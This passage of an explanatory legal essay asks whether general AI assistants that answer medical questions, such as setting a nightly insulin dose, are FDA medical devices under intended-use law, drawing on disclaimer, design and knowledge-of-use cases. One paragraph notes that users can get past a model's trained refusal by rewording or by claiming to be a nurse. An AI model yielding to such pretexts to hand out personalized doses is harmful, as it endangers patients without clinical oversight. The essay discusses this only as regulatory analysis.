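# When a general AI assistant does clinical work despite its disclaimers: legal tests and behavioral evaluation

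## The gap between what an assistant says it is and what it does

A general AI assistant is a chat product that a company offers for any topic and that no regulator has authorized as a medical product. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use these assistants to draft letters and fix spreadsheets, but also to ask about rashes, lab results and doses. The companies usually state that their assistants do not diagnose or treat anyone, yet the assistants often answer these medical questions.

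In the United States, this mismatch can have legal consequences. Software can be a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. So a regulator or researcher assessing a general assistant has to work out what the system does, and the maker's description only partly answers that question.

Many people use AI chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults said they use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week were bringing health questions to ChatGPT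 by July 2026, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI figures reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

The OpenAI number counts people who use ChatGPT for health topics, whether or not their questions are clinical. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these users as including people navigating insurance, building healthier habits, and trying to understand lab results. The Pew figure on symptoms comes closer to measuring clinical work, but it covers why people asked, not what the chatbot answered.

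### Where to look for the declared role

An assistant's declared role is what the system is for and is not for, as stated by its maker, in its interface or in the model's own output. These statements may conflict.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health section of its chatbot, with the statement that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an opinion piece from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law center at Harvard). That same month the company published *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a policy paper that includes stories from users. In one, a tax professional in San Francisco typed in the symptoms of her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family had attributed it to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and stroke. The mother measured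 her blood pressure and went to a hospital because of the reading. By June OpenAI was advertising a newer model as better at "recognizing when urgent care may be needed."

These statements are all consistent if "diagnosis" means a formal finding by a clinician and a warning about a possible stroke is only information. But deciding how urgently a person with given symptoms needs care is also a triage nurse's job. Someone who read only the launch statement would have a quite different idea of the product from someone who read only the stroke story.

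The second place is the interface, which includes section names, suggested questions, buttons, and any notice near the text box. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) invites US users to connect Apple Health and their medical records so that the chatbot can discuss their information in context. A person who sees a button for importing medical records will draw some conclusion about what the product is for, regardless of the terms of use.

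The model may also write disclaimers of its own, saying that it is not a doctor or that its answer is not medical advice. Advice to see a doctor should be counted separately, because clinicians give that advice too, and "go to the emergency room now" is itself a judgment about the patient. Every user gets the same company terms, but the model composes its disclaimers anew in each conversation, so one user may get a prominent warning and another none. The company influences these disclaimers through training, but nobody there writes their exact wording.

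### What makes something a medical device

The US definition stands in section 201(h)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It opens with a list of things, from "instrument" and "machine" to "contrivance," and extends the list to similar or related articles and their parts. An article on that list is a device if it meets any one of three conditions:

- One of two official compendia, the National Formulary or the United States Pharmacopoeia, recognizes it.
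- Its intended use is to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease.
- Its intended effect is on the structure or a function of the body, and it does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolized. (This last part keeps most drugs out.)

The definition ends by excluding certain software functions listed in section 520(o) of the Act. One of these is software that is for encouraging a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease.

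The resulting category is very wide. FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* gives examples ranging from tongue depressors and bedpans to blood glucose meters and closed-loop artificial pancreas systems, which measure a person's glucose and adjust the insulin automatically.

Two of the three conditions depend on the product's purpose, and none mentions a technology, which is what people mean when they say that FDA regulates by intended use. The agency infers the maker's "objective intent" from statements, design and circumstances, not from the maker's private intentions. Whether a product is built with AI does not determine whether it is a device. FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by November 2025, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a discussion paper that agency staff wrote for an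 advisory committee.

FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an earlier paper for the same committee, shows that products built on the same technology can have very different purposes. In FDA's example, one foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, could underlie both a tool that identifies tumor tissue on a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. FDA's general view in the paper is that foundation models are not meant to have a specific medical device use, but a product built on one may well have such a use. (Neither paper sets policy.) General assistants fit awkwardly between the two because they are finished products that the public already uses, but their makers have not tied them to any particular medical purpose.

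FDA's practice of judging software function by function is also hard to apply to a general assistant. *Step 1*, the agency's online guide for developers, has them list their product's functions and ask whether each has a medical purpose. That works for an app with a symptom checker on one screen and an appointment calendar on another, but an assistant has no such list, because its functions are whatever users can get it to do. FDA conceded in 2024 that uncertainty about a generative product's output can make it hard to determine the bounds of its intended use, and therefore whether it is a device.

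Quite a lot follows from the answer. FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely decides what a company must do before it can sell. FDA describes three main routes:

- *Premarket approval*, for high-risk devices. The company has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, without leaning on an earlier product.
- *Premarket notification*, known as 510(k), for low to moderate risk. The company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
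- *De Novo classification*, for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no such predecessor.

The lowest-risk devices generally don't need this review. But unless a regulation exempts them, all device makers have continuing duties to register with FDA, list their devices, keep a quality system, and report problems, corrections and removals to FDA. For some types of device, FDA adds special controls, which can include clinical data and labeling with instructions for use, warnings and a summary of clinical testing.

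In its policy paper, OpenAI asks FDA for a clearer route for consumer AI medical devices. It objects that the traditional disease-by-disease evaluation could require a company to supply performance data for every potential disease, which it calls neither feasible nor necessary. The objection is understandable from a company whose product covers every topic. In making the request, OpenAI treats consumer AI medical devices as a real kind of product, though it does not admit that ChatGPT is one.

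Even when software meets the definition of a device, FDA may choose not to enforce any requirements that apply to it. The agency uses this "enforcement discretion" for some low-risk software. One of FDA's examples is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis when their anxiety rises.

### A question about insulin

Suppose a person with diabetes injects long-acting insulin, which works slowly over many hours, and their morning glucose readings have been high all week. In the evening, they type the readings and their current dose into a general assistant and ask how many units to take that night. The assistant writes that it is not a doctor and then names a dose.

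The timing is realistic, since OpenAI reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low while the person sleeps, and too little leaves it high. High morning readings have more than one possible cause, and more insulin is the right response to only some of them, so anyone who names a dose has in effect judged the cause too.

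The generative AI products on which FDA focuses its oversight include those that analyze a specific patient's information and give patient-specific treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers. A dose for tonight, worked out from this person's readings, is such a recommendation, but the assistant's maker did not offer the product for that purpose. A useful term for this is *device-like output*, meaning output that would count as a device function if it came from software offered for that use. The disclaimer does not change the number of units, and the person can inject that number whether or not they took the disclaimer seriously.

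In a second version, a physician asks the same question about a patient and gets the same answer, perhaps word for word. The physician can check the dose against the chart and their own training, which the patient at home mostly cannot. The law may also treat the two cases differently, because Congress exempted some software that supports professionals' decisions from device regulation. But the assistant may have only the phrasing to go on, which is weak evidence of who is asking because anyone can type "my patient."

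### Four questions that people run together

Arguments about cases like this one tend to slide between four questions:

1. What does the output do?
2. What does the maker intend?
3. What do users do with the product?
4. Is it safe?

In the insulin case, what the output does is the easiest to establish, because anyone who reads the exchange can see that it sets a treatment dose. Readers can tell much less about what the maker intended. The maker may have tried and failed to train the model to avoid dosing, may never have considered insulin, or may be happy with the answer. Readers also can't tell what happened next. The user might have injected the dose, read it to a nurse over the phone, or been a researcher without diabetes. Nor does the exchange establish that the dose was unsafe, since it may be exactly what an endocrinologist would have chosen.

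That last possibility causes the most confusion. If the dose is right, the assistant has still set a dose. OpenAI's stroke story has the same structure: the warning was apparently correct and may have saved someone's sight, and the output still went from one person's symptoms to a possible diagnosis and a level of urgency. Good outcomes are evidence on the fourth question only. (User satisfaction is weak evidence even there. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, but a patient who got a plausible wrong answer might say the same.)

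An answer with no clinical function can also cause medical harm. Suppose the person with diabetes has run out of insulin and asks when the pharmacy closes. The assistant gives the wrong time, so the person arrives too late and goes without insulin overnight.

The other questions can just as easily have different answers. A user can ask for a general explanation of how long-acting insulin works, get something close to an encyclopedia entry, and then use it to raise their own dose, which is a clinical use of non-clinical output. The output can also differ from what the maker intended. FDA gives the example of a product meant to summarize a patient's visit with a clinician. If the model invents a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit, the output includes a new diagnosis even though the maker's purpose is still to summarize.

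The Petrie-Flom Center piece by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile shows how tempting it is to merge the four. It points to the risk of false negatives and misleading advice, predicts that people will use ChatGPT Health for a lingering cough to avoid the cost of a doctor, and argues that a product without guardrails against such use has that use built into its design. It concludes that the product's intended use includes symptom-based diagnosis. Inferring intent from predictable use is a serious legal argument, and it depends on what FDA may count as evidence of intent. The risk of bad advice supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a chatbot that diagnosed every cough correctly would be at least as much of a diagnostic product as one that got half of them wrong. Under FDA's approach, risk matters mainly after a product meets the definition of a device, when the agency decides which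 class it belongs in and whether to enforce the rules against it.

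## How US law decides what a product is for

A one-paragraph federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, sets out what may show a device maker's intent. FDA last revised it in a final rule, *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), published in the Federal Register with a long preamble replying to objections.

A parallel regulation covers drugs, and most of the court cases concern drugs. Those cases carry over to software because the statute defines drugs and devices in much the same way. An article can fall into either category because its seller intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body.

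### What counts as evidence of intent

*Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the current text in the government's online code (the eCFR), defines an article's intended uses by the intent of the "persons legally responsible for the labeling" or their representatives. For a general assistant, this is most naturally the company that offers it to the public. A user's hopes for the assistant don't settle its intended use.

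The regulation names three kinds of evidence:

- *Expressions.* These include labeling claims, advertising, and spoken or written statements. OpenAI's advertisement about recognizing when someone may need urgent care belongs here, and so does its statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis.
- *Design or composition.* This covers how the maker built the product and what it contains.
- *Circumstances of distribution.* In past cases these have included the place of sale, such as a rock concert, and the repackaging of a bulk product into small plastic bags. For an assistant, they might include a deal to install it in a chain of clinics.

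A separate clause deals with what a company knows about how people use its product, which can also count in some circumstances.

It is unclear whether a model's output counts as a statement by the company or as part of the product's design. FDA describes a firm's representatives as individuals and corporate entities, and a model is neither, though a user may well take an assistant's offer to interpret a blood test as a statement by the company. The output fits better under design, as something the company built the product to produce. Even this is difficult to apply, because a company builds an assistant to answer almost anything and may never have thought about blood tests.

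A company can narrow the inquiry by applying for clearance. When it submits a new device through the 510(k) route, FDA determines the intended use solely from the proposed labeling, as Judge Lipez (2023) explained in *United States of America v. William Facteau*, a prosecution over a sinus device. The wider search for objective intent applies to devices FDA has already cleared. Courts have also used it for products whose sellers never applied to FDA, and a general assistant is such a product.

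### When another company builds on the product

Under the regulation, an article's intended uses may change after its manufacturer has put it on the market. A packer, distributor or seller that intends the article for different uses than its supplier did must provide adequate labeling for the new uses.

For example, whipped-cream chargers, small cartridges of nitrous oxide, are a cooking supply when a cookware shop sells them. Lawrence Teiman marked the gas "For Food Use Only," but he sold the chargers alongside drug paraphernalia in his shop and on a website called Bongmart.com. A federal judge sentenced him in 2001. FDA explained that by selling the chargers as a drug to be inhaled, he had delivered a "misbranded" drug, meaning one whose labeling does not meet the Act's requirements.

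Suppose a startup licenses a general model, instructs it to act as a diabetes coach, and sells the result as an app that suggests nightly insulin doses. The startup's own advertising shows what the app is for. The model developer's terms of use do not change that purpose, even if they forbid all medical uses. Better labeling would not be enough to make the app lawful, because a device for dosing insulin would normally also need FDA authorization.

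The developer's intent depends on its own statements, design choices and dealings, so the startup's intent does not automatically become the developer's. The case against the developer would be stronger if it tuned a version of the model for dosing or advertised the startup's app as a success.

The regulation doesn't fit AI models perfectly, because it was evidently written for goods that pass from one business to the next, like the cartridges. A model usually stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can update it overnight and change the doses that the startup's app suggests. The later seller's labeling may then describe a product that no longer behaves as it did.

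A developer may also add the new use itself, by opening a health section in its own assistant. Its own advertising can then change what the product is for. A company that plans a major change to the intended use of an FDA-cleared device must submit a new premarket notification at least 90 days before marketing it for that use. A general assistant has no cleared use, so the first question is whether the new section makes it a device.

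### Three disclaimers that failed, and a missing label

Sellers have often tried to settle a product's legal status by how they label it. Courts have not been persuaded, although some of these rulings were narrower than later quotations suggest.

In *United States of America v. Storage Spaces Designated Nos. "8" and "49"* (1985), Judge Choy wrote, "Self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent." In the early 1980s, the California firm in that case sold powders as incense, under names like Supertoot and Peruvian Flake, and advertised them as "Not for drug use." An FDA inspector gathered evidence that they were cocaine substitutes. The firm's general manager had admitted selling such substitutes, and an employee arrested for cocaine possession had about 2,000 leaflets headed "Cocaine" that offered a synthetic at 25% off the street price and explained how to order it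 from the firm.

FDA's preamble says that case concluded that the incense was in fact a drug. The court had only upheld search warrants, which required probable cause, and no criminal case was pending. When the firms asked the Supreme Court to step in, the Justice Department's *Memorandum for the United States in Opposition* (1986) still described them as "allegedly" making cocaine substitutes.

James Carlson's shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs labeled "not for human consumption." According to the Justice Department, the drugs were disguised as products including potpourri, glass cleaner and "Role-X Watch Cleaner." The staff knew that customers took them as drugs. The trial judge told the jurors that intended use was "what a reasonable person would conclude" the seller intended from all the relevant information, even if the seller claimed otherwise or made no claims. The jury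 convicted Carlson, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed in *United States v. James Robert Carlson* (Murphy, 2016). The appeal was about other questions, mainly what the defendants knew about the drugs' chemistry.

A disclaimer can become evidence for the prosecution. Shontay Dessart sold the active ingredients of Viagra, Cialis and other prescription drugs online from his home in Wisconsin, marked "for research only." His website carried a long notice that discussed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and stated that the products were not drugs or medical devices. Agents found flavorings and materials for making chewable tablets, which research chemicals would not normally need, and customers testified at trial. The judge told the jurors that they were "not bound by any claims or statements" of the seller if other evidence of intended use conflicted with them.

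Dessart argued on appeal that the government had not proved an intent to deceive, which the felony charges required. In *United States of America v. Shontay Dessart*, Judge Sykes (2016) thought there was ample evidence of intent, including the disclaimer, which showed that Dessart knew the law he was evading. A careful medical disclaimer on an assistant would likewise show that the company had foreseen medical questions, but it would not show deceit, because a company can foresee a use and sincerely want to prevent it.

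The fourth case involved a product with no label. In June 2001 an undercover officer bought balloons of nitrous oxide in a stadium parking lot during a rock concert in Washington. The sellers argued that without labeling or advertising they had made no representation that could turn the gas into a drug. Judge Hogan (2001) disagreed in *United States v. Travia*. He reasoned that buyers knew from the setting what they were getting, so the missing label "may actually bolster the evidence" of intent. This was a pretrial ruling that reinstated the charges, so it rested on the government's allegations. It still means that a company could not protect itself simply by never mentioning medicine.

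### Why a general assistant is a harder case

These sellers used disclaimers to hide a single obvious use. Judge Choy's opinion mentions no one who bought Supertoot as a room scent. Once a court rejected the disclaimer, it had no other real use to consider. A general AI assistant does have other real uses, such as drafting letters and fixing spreadsheets, so a statement that it is not a medical product may be an honest description of most of what it does.

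Teiman's whipped-cream chargers are a closer comparison because they had a lawful use and many people bought them for it. The way he sold them counted against him. By the same reasoning, the setting in which an assistant answers a medical question would matter. A general chat window resembles a cookware shop that sells chargers, while a section named "Health" with a button for importing medical records starts to suggest that the seller expects a particular use.

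The comparison also changes if a regulator looks at one function at a time, as FDA prefers to do with software. The assistant as a whole has many uses, but telling a particular person how much insulin to take tonight has only one. For that function, "this is not medical advice" conflicts with the evident use about as much as "not for human consumption" did on Carlson's products. But Carlson chose what to sell, while an assistant's maker may never have decided to offer insulin dosing, and the function's existence doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

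In the most quotable case, the California firm complained that the government was relying on what consumers did with the incense. Choy answered in a footnote that the government relied primarily on how the firm promoted and advertised the products. The decision is therefore good authority for ignoring a label that contradicts the seller's other marketing, but much weaker authority against a maker whose marketing and disclaimers agree.

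### Design as evidence

Design evidence could matter more for such a maker. Commenters asked FDA to drop the words "design or composition" from the 2021 rule, arguing that a product's characteristics do not determine its use. FDA kept the words, replying that it had long considered such evidence. In one of its examples, a company makes a stent, a small tube that holds open a passage in the body, and declares one use for it but sizes it for another.

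*Facteau* involved strong evidence of this kind. In 2006 FDA cleared Acclarent's Stratus device as a spacer to hold a sinus open after surgery. Its balloon had tiny pores, and the instructions were to fill it with saline, which would moisten the area for up to 14 days. But Acclarent's project specification called for a device that would deliver a steroid, Kenalog-40, over those 14 days. The designers had matched the pores to the steroid's thickness, so saline, which is much thinner, ran straight out.

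Stratus therefore worked poorly for its declared use but well for an undeclared one. Acclarent also promoted the undeclared use heavily. At a 2008 conference that the company sponsored, two surgeons demonstrated the device with the steroid, and one showed the saline escaping. A jury convicted the former chief executive, William Facteau, and the former head of sales, Patrick Fabian, of misdemeanors, and the First Circuit affirmed in December 2023. Lipez applied the older wording of the regulation, which did not mention design, but still described the pores in detail.

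FDA's other main examples are more mixed. The seller of Pets Smellfree, a pet food additive containing the antibiotic chlortetracycline, promoted it as a way to reduce odor. According to the Federal Register preamble, the Tenth Circuit looked at how the product worked and held in 1994 that it was a drug, relying heavily on expert testimony that the antibiotic reduced bacteria in the animals' mouths and digestive systems.

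In the other case, AbTox won FDA clearance for a small gas sterilizer and then sold a large one, which also differed in acid concentration and number of cycles. The clearance covered only solid stainless-steel instruments, and nobody was likely to pay about $100,000 for a machine limited to those when cheaper ones existed. AbTox promoted the large model for general use. Some hospitals used it on brass eye instruments, and the resulting residue injured patients' eyes.

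FDA cites *United States v. Caputo, Ross A* (2008) to support using a product's design as evidence of its intended use. But Judge Easterbrook's opinion said the intended use had changed because AbTox had promoted the large machine for all kinds of instruments. The design differences did more to show that it was a different machine from the one FDA had cleared. The lack of any market for the cleared use also suggests that the machine was intended for something else. That reasoning doesn't carry over to general assistants, because people plainly want them for things other than clinical work.

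For software, these cases suggest asking whether a design choice makes sense without the medical use. The ability to name an insulin dose can come from the same broad training that lets a model explain tax rules, so by itself it is weak evidence. Importing medical records has few purposes outside health, though a company could say that it only helps people organize and understand them. Training a model on thousands of dosing questions, with endocrinologists grading the answers, would come close to matching the pores to the steroid. (Developers' health benchmarks raise the same issue.)

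A product's name can also be evidence of its intended use. FDA's examples include calling a device "CardioCalm," though the agency says none of its examples is necessarily decisive.

### Is a refusal a lock?

Some commenters worried that design evidence would discourage products with several possible uses. FDA replied with the example of software that has a built-in but "locked out" device function. When a company submits the software for review, the agency may not always review that function, because it is not part of the submission. The company must get any authorization the function needs before unlocking it.

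An assistant's maker might say that its guardrails do the same thing. If the company trains the model to refuse requests for insulin doses, it could argue that it has disabled the capability, even though the capability is still in the model, and that the assistant should not be judged by what it could do if someone enabled it again.

This argument has two problems. First, FDA was discussing software that a company had submitted for review, where the agency knows which functions are included. It did not suggest that locking a function keeps an unreviewed product outside the device rules. Second, the company in FDA's example decides when to unlock the function. A trained refusal is a tendency of the model, and a user may get around it by rewording the request or claiming to be a nurse. If ten people ask for a dose and two receive one, the function is available to some of the company's customers.

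Other controls come closer. A company could run a separate filter that blocks any answer containing a personalized dose, or disconnect the assistant from glucose readings. Evaluators could then test how often ordinary users get past the control. A refusal that held up in such testing would deserve much more weight than a disclaimer, because the company would be turning away people who want doses. Dessart, by contrast, could print "for research only" on every bottle and still make every sale.

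### Is safety training like a safety warning?

Another passage in the preamble might help an assistant's maker. Doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a use that FDA has not approved. If the drug's maker sends them specific safety information and warnings to reduce the risk to those patients, FDA would not consider that relevant to intended use. The policy makes sense, since a company that feared legal consequences might not warn doctors of a danger.

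Makers of assistants face a similar problem. People will ask about chest pain whatever the terms of use say, and a company should not be worse off for training its model to handle the question safely. If all medical safety training counted as evidence of a medical purpose, the legally cautious choice would be to leave the model bad at medicine.

But a warning to doctors doesn't change the drug, whereas training changes an AI assistant and may make it better at the use in question. FDA's example also involves professionals who can weigh a warning against what they know about the patient, while an assistant's users are often patients.

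What the training teaches therefore matters. Teaching a model to withhold a dose and explain the danger of guessing is close to FDA's warning. If the model learns to calculate doses more accurately, the company has improved a treatment function, even if its only motive was to prevent harm. Training a model to recognize emergencies is harder to classify because it protects people who would have asked anyway, but also produces an assistant that judges how urgently someone needs care. The 2021 rule predates ChatGPT, and its preamble does not settle the question for products like this.

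### The case for counting only claims

FDA could avoid these difficulties by looking only at what the maker claims for its product in the marketplace, and several commenters urged it to rely mainly or entirely on such promotional claims. A company would then control its product's legal status through its marketing, and would not have to guess what a regulator might infer from the product's design or customers. This would clearly appeal to the maker of a general-purpose product.

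FDA first replies that the statute refers to what is "intended" and never mentions what is "claimed." The agency took this point from the four dissenting justices in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), a Supreme Court case about its attempt to regulate cigarettes. The majority decided the case on other grounds and left the question open, so neither FDA nor its opponents can cite the Court as having settled it.

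The second, practical reply is that a seller could otherwise escape regulation by saying nothing or by lying. FDA described a man who imported dextromethorphan, an ingredient in some cough suppressants, and sold it for recreational use. Five customers died in the four months that his company operated. Dextromethorphan was not a controlled drug, so prosecutors could not use the drug-control laws and relied instead on FDA's jurisdiction over the product. Some commenters suggested relying on other food and drug powers, or on action after a product reaches the market. FDA answered that Congress created premarket review because acting afterward does not prevent the harm.

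Claims matter more for some products than for others. A court once held that honey, which has almost no drug effect, was a drug because its seller called it a panacea. FDA argues that a product with a real effect on the body can be a drug without any claims. It says courts have rarely, if ever, excluded other evidence because it was not promotional.

That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the other evidence was enough. In the incense and sterilizer cases, the courts relied heavily on promotion. The best precedent for proceeding without any claims by the seller is *Travia*, a trial court's ruling on a set of allegations. FDA has strong support for asking a court to consider all the evidence, but less for trying to win on design alone against a company with many legitimate customers and consistent disclaimers.

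Even a rule based only on companies' claims might not clear the large AI companies. OpenAI published the stroke story and later advertised a model's skill at recognizing urgent cases, and a regulator could start with those statements.

### The First Amendment objection

Using a company's statements against it also raises a constitutional problem. Doctors may lawfully use a cleared device for purposes that FDA has not cleared ("off-label" use). Some argue that the government should therefore not be able to convict the device's maker for making true statements about a lawful use.

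The jury in *Facteau* acquitted both executives of the charges that required intent to defraud or mislead, and found that they had made no false or misleading statements. In a brief supporting them, the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which has long fought FDA over this issue, argued that the main remaining evidence against them was truthful speech. That argument gives too little weight to the device's pores, though the prosecution did use many of the company's statements.

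FDA's main answer is that the law may use speech as evidence of intent without punishing the speech. The Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), and the preamble quotes some everyday parallels. For example, whether a glass pipe counts as illegal drug paraphernalia depends on whether someone intends it for use with drugs, and a court may determine that from what the seller says.

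As a fallback, FDA also argues that premarket review passes *Central Hudson*, the Supreme Court's test for restrictions on commercial speech. Under that test, speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity gets no protection. Restrictions on other commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be suitably tailored to it. FDA says premarket review meets this standard because it requires companies to support their claims with evidence and does not ban accurate ones.

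The courts have not always agreed with the government. The Food and Drug Law Institute's commentary *U.S. v. Facteau* lists several earlier cases the government lost, including *United States v. Caronia* (2012) in the Second Circuit. Some commenters read *Caronia* as ruling out the use of truthful promotion as evidence of intended use. FDA pointed out that the same court said in 2016 that it had left that possibility open.

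In the sterilizer case, Easterbrook had observed that it seems odd to silence the manufacturer, which knows the most about an off-label use, when newspapers and hospitals may discuss it. But he also reasoned that if FDA could not hold companies to the limits they accept in return for clearance, it might refuse to clear products that have risky additional uses, and patients would lose the safe uses too. He did not have to choose, because AbTox could not lawfully sell the large sterilizer for any purpose.

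The First Circuit held that using promotional speech as evidence of a device's intended use does not implicate the First Amendment, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Facteau* (2023). It also rejected the argument that "intended use" is too vague to support a conviction. Facteau and Fabian asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the government opposed their request in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues.

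An AI company that had received no comparable warning about its assistant might have a stronger vagueness argument than AbTox's executives did. FDA had published guidance on changes to sterilizers, written to AbTox repeatedly and sent inspectors, so the executives could hardly claim that the rules were unclear.

Assistants also blur the distinction between speech and product, on which FDA's main answer depends. In *Facteau*, the court could treat speech about a balloon as evidence and the balloon itself as the regulated product. An assistant's output is itself language. The First Circuit's reasoning would apply fairly directly if a regulator relied on the company's advertisements to show intent. But if the regulator relied on the assistant's answer about insulin, that answer would be both evidence of the product's intended use and the thing that needed FDA's authorization.

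## When actual use counts as evidence

A company can leave medicine out of its advertising and still know that customers use its product for medical purposes. Makers of general assistants are usually in this position. OpenAI publishes the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, so a regulator could easily show that the company knows about them, but it is much harder to say what that knowledge proves.

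Whether a product is a medical device depends on the seller's intent, so customers' behavior is only indirect evidence. A regulator has to argue that people use the product for a medical purpose, that the seller knows this, and that the seller has adopted that purpose by continuing to sell the product in the same way. The last step is the weakest, because a seller can know about a use without intending it, as when a hardware store knows that some people buy crowbars for burglary.

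### The knowledge clause and its exception

Under the intended-use regulation in the eCFR, one way to show objective intent is to show that an article is "offered or used" for some purpose missing from both its labeling and its advertising, and that the company responsible for the labeling knows this. The clause makes the company's knowledge relevant but doesn't specify how much weight it carries.

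The words "or used" cover a company that never offered its product for the purpose in question. The 1988 version said "offered and used." During the 2021 rulemaking, a commenter asked FDA to delete "or used," arguing that a company does not control what doctors do with its product. FDA replied in the Federal Register that the company's knowledge of the use may be relevant, whether or not the company controls it.

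Under an exception in the same sentence of the regulation, FDA will not regard a company as intending an "unapproved new use" for a device solely because the company knows that health care providers prescribe or use it that way. Without the exception, a stent maker that heard surgeons were putting its stents somewhere new might have to police its customers or risk prosecution.

FDA and the Justice Department had sometimes said this before, but it was not in the regulation. The law firm Ropes & Gray described the long dispute in *A Question of Intent* (2021). Manufacturers had worried for decades that the knowledge clause could make ordinary off-label prescribing evidence against them. FDA proposed a revision in 2015 and issued a final rule in 2017 with a "totality of the evidence" standard, then postponed it indefinitely after industry groups objected. The 2021 rule replaced it.

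The exception applies only if the device is already approved, cleared, otherwise authorized, or exempt from premarket notification, and only if its users are health care providers. FDA defines providers as people with a state license or other state authority to prescribe, order, administer or use medical products professionally, which excludes patients at home.

The word "solely" narrows it further, because knowledge of off-label use can still count in combination with other evidence. One commenter asked FDA to remove the word for that reason, but FDA kept it and confirmed this reading. Ropes & Gray predicted that FDA would usually point to something besides knowledge, so that it was never relying on knowledge "solely." The firm represented an industry group that had petitioned FDA on related rules, but the prediction follows fairly naturally from the wording. FDA did say that knowledge of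 off-label use, combined with a communication that falls within one of its "safe harbors" (types of speech, such as some scientific exchange, to which it does not intend to object), would not be decisive without other evidence.

### Products with no lawful medical use

A general assistant falls outside the exception. Under footnote 5 of the 2021 preamble, FDA's position on knowledge applies only to products already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use. The preamble's definition of products "unapproved for any medical use" expressly includes things sold for non-medical purposes, such as cosmetics, conventional foods and dietary supplements. An assistant that a company offers for letters and spreadsheets also has a non-medical purpose.

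A footnote in a preamble does not have the force of a regulation, but the regulation's wording supports the same conclusion. It protects companies from a finding that they intend a *new* use for an authorized device, and a product with no authorized use cannot have a new use in this sense.

In the insulin example, the exception does not cover the patient who asks for tonight's dose, because the assistant is not an authorized device and the patient is not a health care provider. A physician who asks the same question meets the provider condition, but the exception still does not apply because the assistant is not an authorized device.

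Suppose a company gets clearance for a narrow tool, such as software that adjusts insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, and then learns that doctors are using it for teenagers. FDA could not treat that knowledge alone as proof of a new intended use. Oddly, a company that never applied for any clearance does not get this protection.

The law firm Mintz read the rule differently in 2023, soon after chatbots began to appear in search engines. Mintz's *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In* says the regulation generally exempts "simple knowledge" of an unapproved medical use. It concludes that even if a company knew people were getting medical advice from its chatbot, FDA could not regulate the chatbot as a device unless the company was somehow promoting or encouraging that use.

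That summary leaves out both limits of the exception, either of which would have kept it from applying to a member of the public using a search engine. Some of the factual assumptions are also out of date. Mintz assumed that developers did not train chatbots to answer medical queries in any particular way, but OpenAI now advertises how well a model recognizes that someone may need urgent care.

But the exception covers only one situation, in which knowledge alone is never enough. Everywhere else the general clause applies, and under it knowledge "may" help to show intent but doesn't necessarily prove it. It would therefore be the opposite mistake to Mintz's to conclude that ChatGPT must be a device because OpenAI knows about its 300 million weekly health users and no exception protects it. Mintz may have been right that FDA would need more than knowledge to regulate the chatbots of 2023,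 but that conclusion would have to rest on the court decisions about actual use, not on the exception.

### Gloves, a sterilizer and a radiation detector

FDA cites several cases in which courts considered how people actually used a product, but the facts of those cases support the agency less than the passages it quotes from them.

Plastic Materials of Puerto Rico made latex gloves and kept some of its stock in a warehouse with rodents. After the government seized gloves and the cornstarch used to powder them, the company argued that the items in the warehouse, including gloves it called "seconds" and "thirds," were not devices because it did not intend to use them as devices. In *United States v. 789 Cases, More or Less* (1992), Judge Pieras found "overwhelming evidence" to the contrary. The company's only customer was the US Department of Defense, which bought only surgeons' gloves and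 dental examination gloves from it. The cornstarch was a special type that the company used only in making gloves.

However, the labels also said surgeons' and dental gloves, and the company had represented the gloves that way. FDA suggests in its preamble that a court limited to promotional claims could have decided the case the other way. That is hard to believe for boxes marked as sterile surgeons' gloves, but more plausible for a bag of cornstarch.

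Pieras also made a point that may matter more to AI companies: a manufacturer that has created a market for its product as a device cannot escape the law by announcing some other, unregulated use. He cited earlier decisions recognizing a "carry-over effect," in which customers keep relying on the seller's original claims after the advertising changes. A company that spent a year promoting its assistant for symptom checking and then added a disclaimer might face this argument, because its users would have learned about that use from the company.

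The sterilizer case involved the MD-200, a machine that ran an electric current through salt water to kill microbes on surgical instruments. Its maker, Halogenic Products, had failed five FDA inspections. The company agreed to admit everything in the government's complaint except that the machine was a device, so the case depended on that point. It argued that the machine never touched a patient and that FDA had never formally classified it.

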